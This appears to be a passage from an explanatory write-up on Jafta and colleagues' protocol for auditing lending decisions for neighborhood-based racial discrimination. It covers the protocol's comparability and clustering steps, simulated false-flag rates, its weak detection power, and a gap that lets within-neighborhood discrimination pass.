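The first step changes which applicants count as alike. Roughly, an applicant earning $50,000 where $40,000 is typical becomes comparable to one earning $80,000 where $70,000 is typical. If income determines who repays, the two are not equal risks, and a lender will object to treating them as if they were. Jafta and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the setting. They accept location as a reason for higher flood insurance premiums but not for a lower credit score, and they want the regulator to state any disagreement before anyone examines the decisions.

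The second step involves a similar judgment. Local job markets may cause decisions to cluster geographically, and the clusters may happen to line up with where a racial group lives. The auditor has to allow for some of this variation, or ordinary clustering will look like discrimination, but allowing for any pattern would hide real discrimination. The protocol represents legitimate variation as a smooth surface and requires the regulator to choose in advance how detailed that surface can be.

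Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated cities, with a target of wrongly flagging 5 percent of fair systems.

| Version of the audit | Fair systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Makes no allowance for legitimate clustering | 15.9% |
| Uses a threshold calibrated on another population | Up to 21.0% |
| Calibrates the threshold on the audited population | 3.4% to 6.2% |

Larger samples made the borrowed threshold relatively worse. This is good evidence against using one numerical limit for every city, but the protocol is weak at detecting unfair systems. Calibration lowered its detection rate from 27.4 to 22.4 percent in the simulations. It therefore missed more than three-quarters of the unfair systems there, so a system that passes may still be unfair.

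The measure also gives more weight to pairs of people whose neighborhoods differ more in racial makeup, and no weight to pairs from similar neighborhoods. A lender that denied Black applicants and approved their equally qualified white neighbors could therefore pass. An auditor who adopts the protocol should also compare applicants of different races within each neighborhood.
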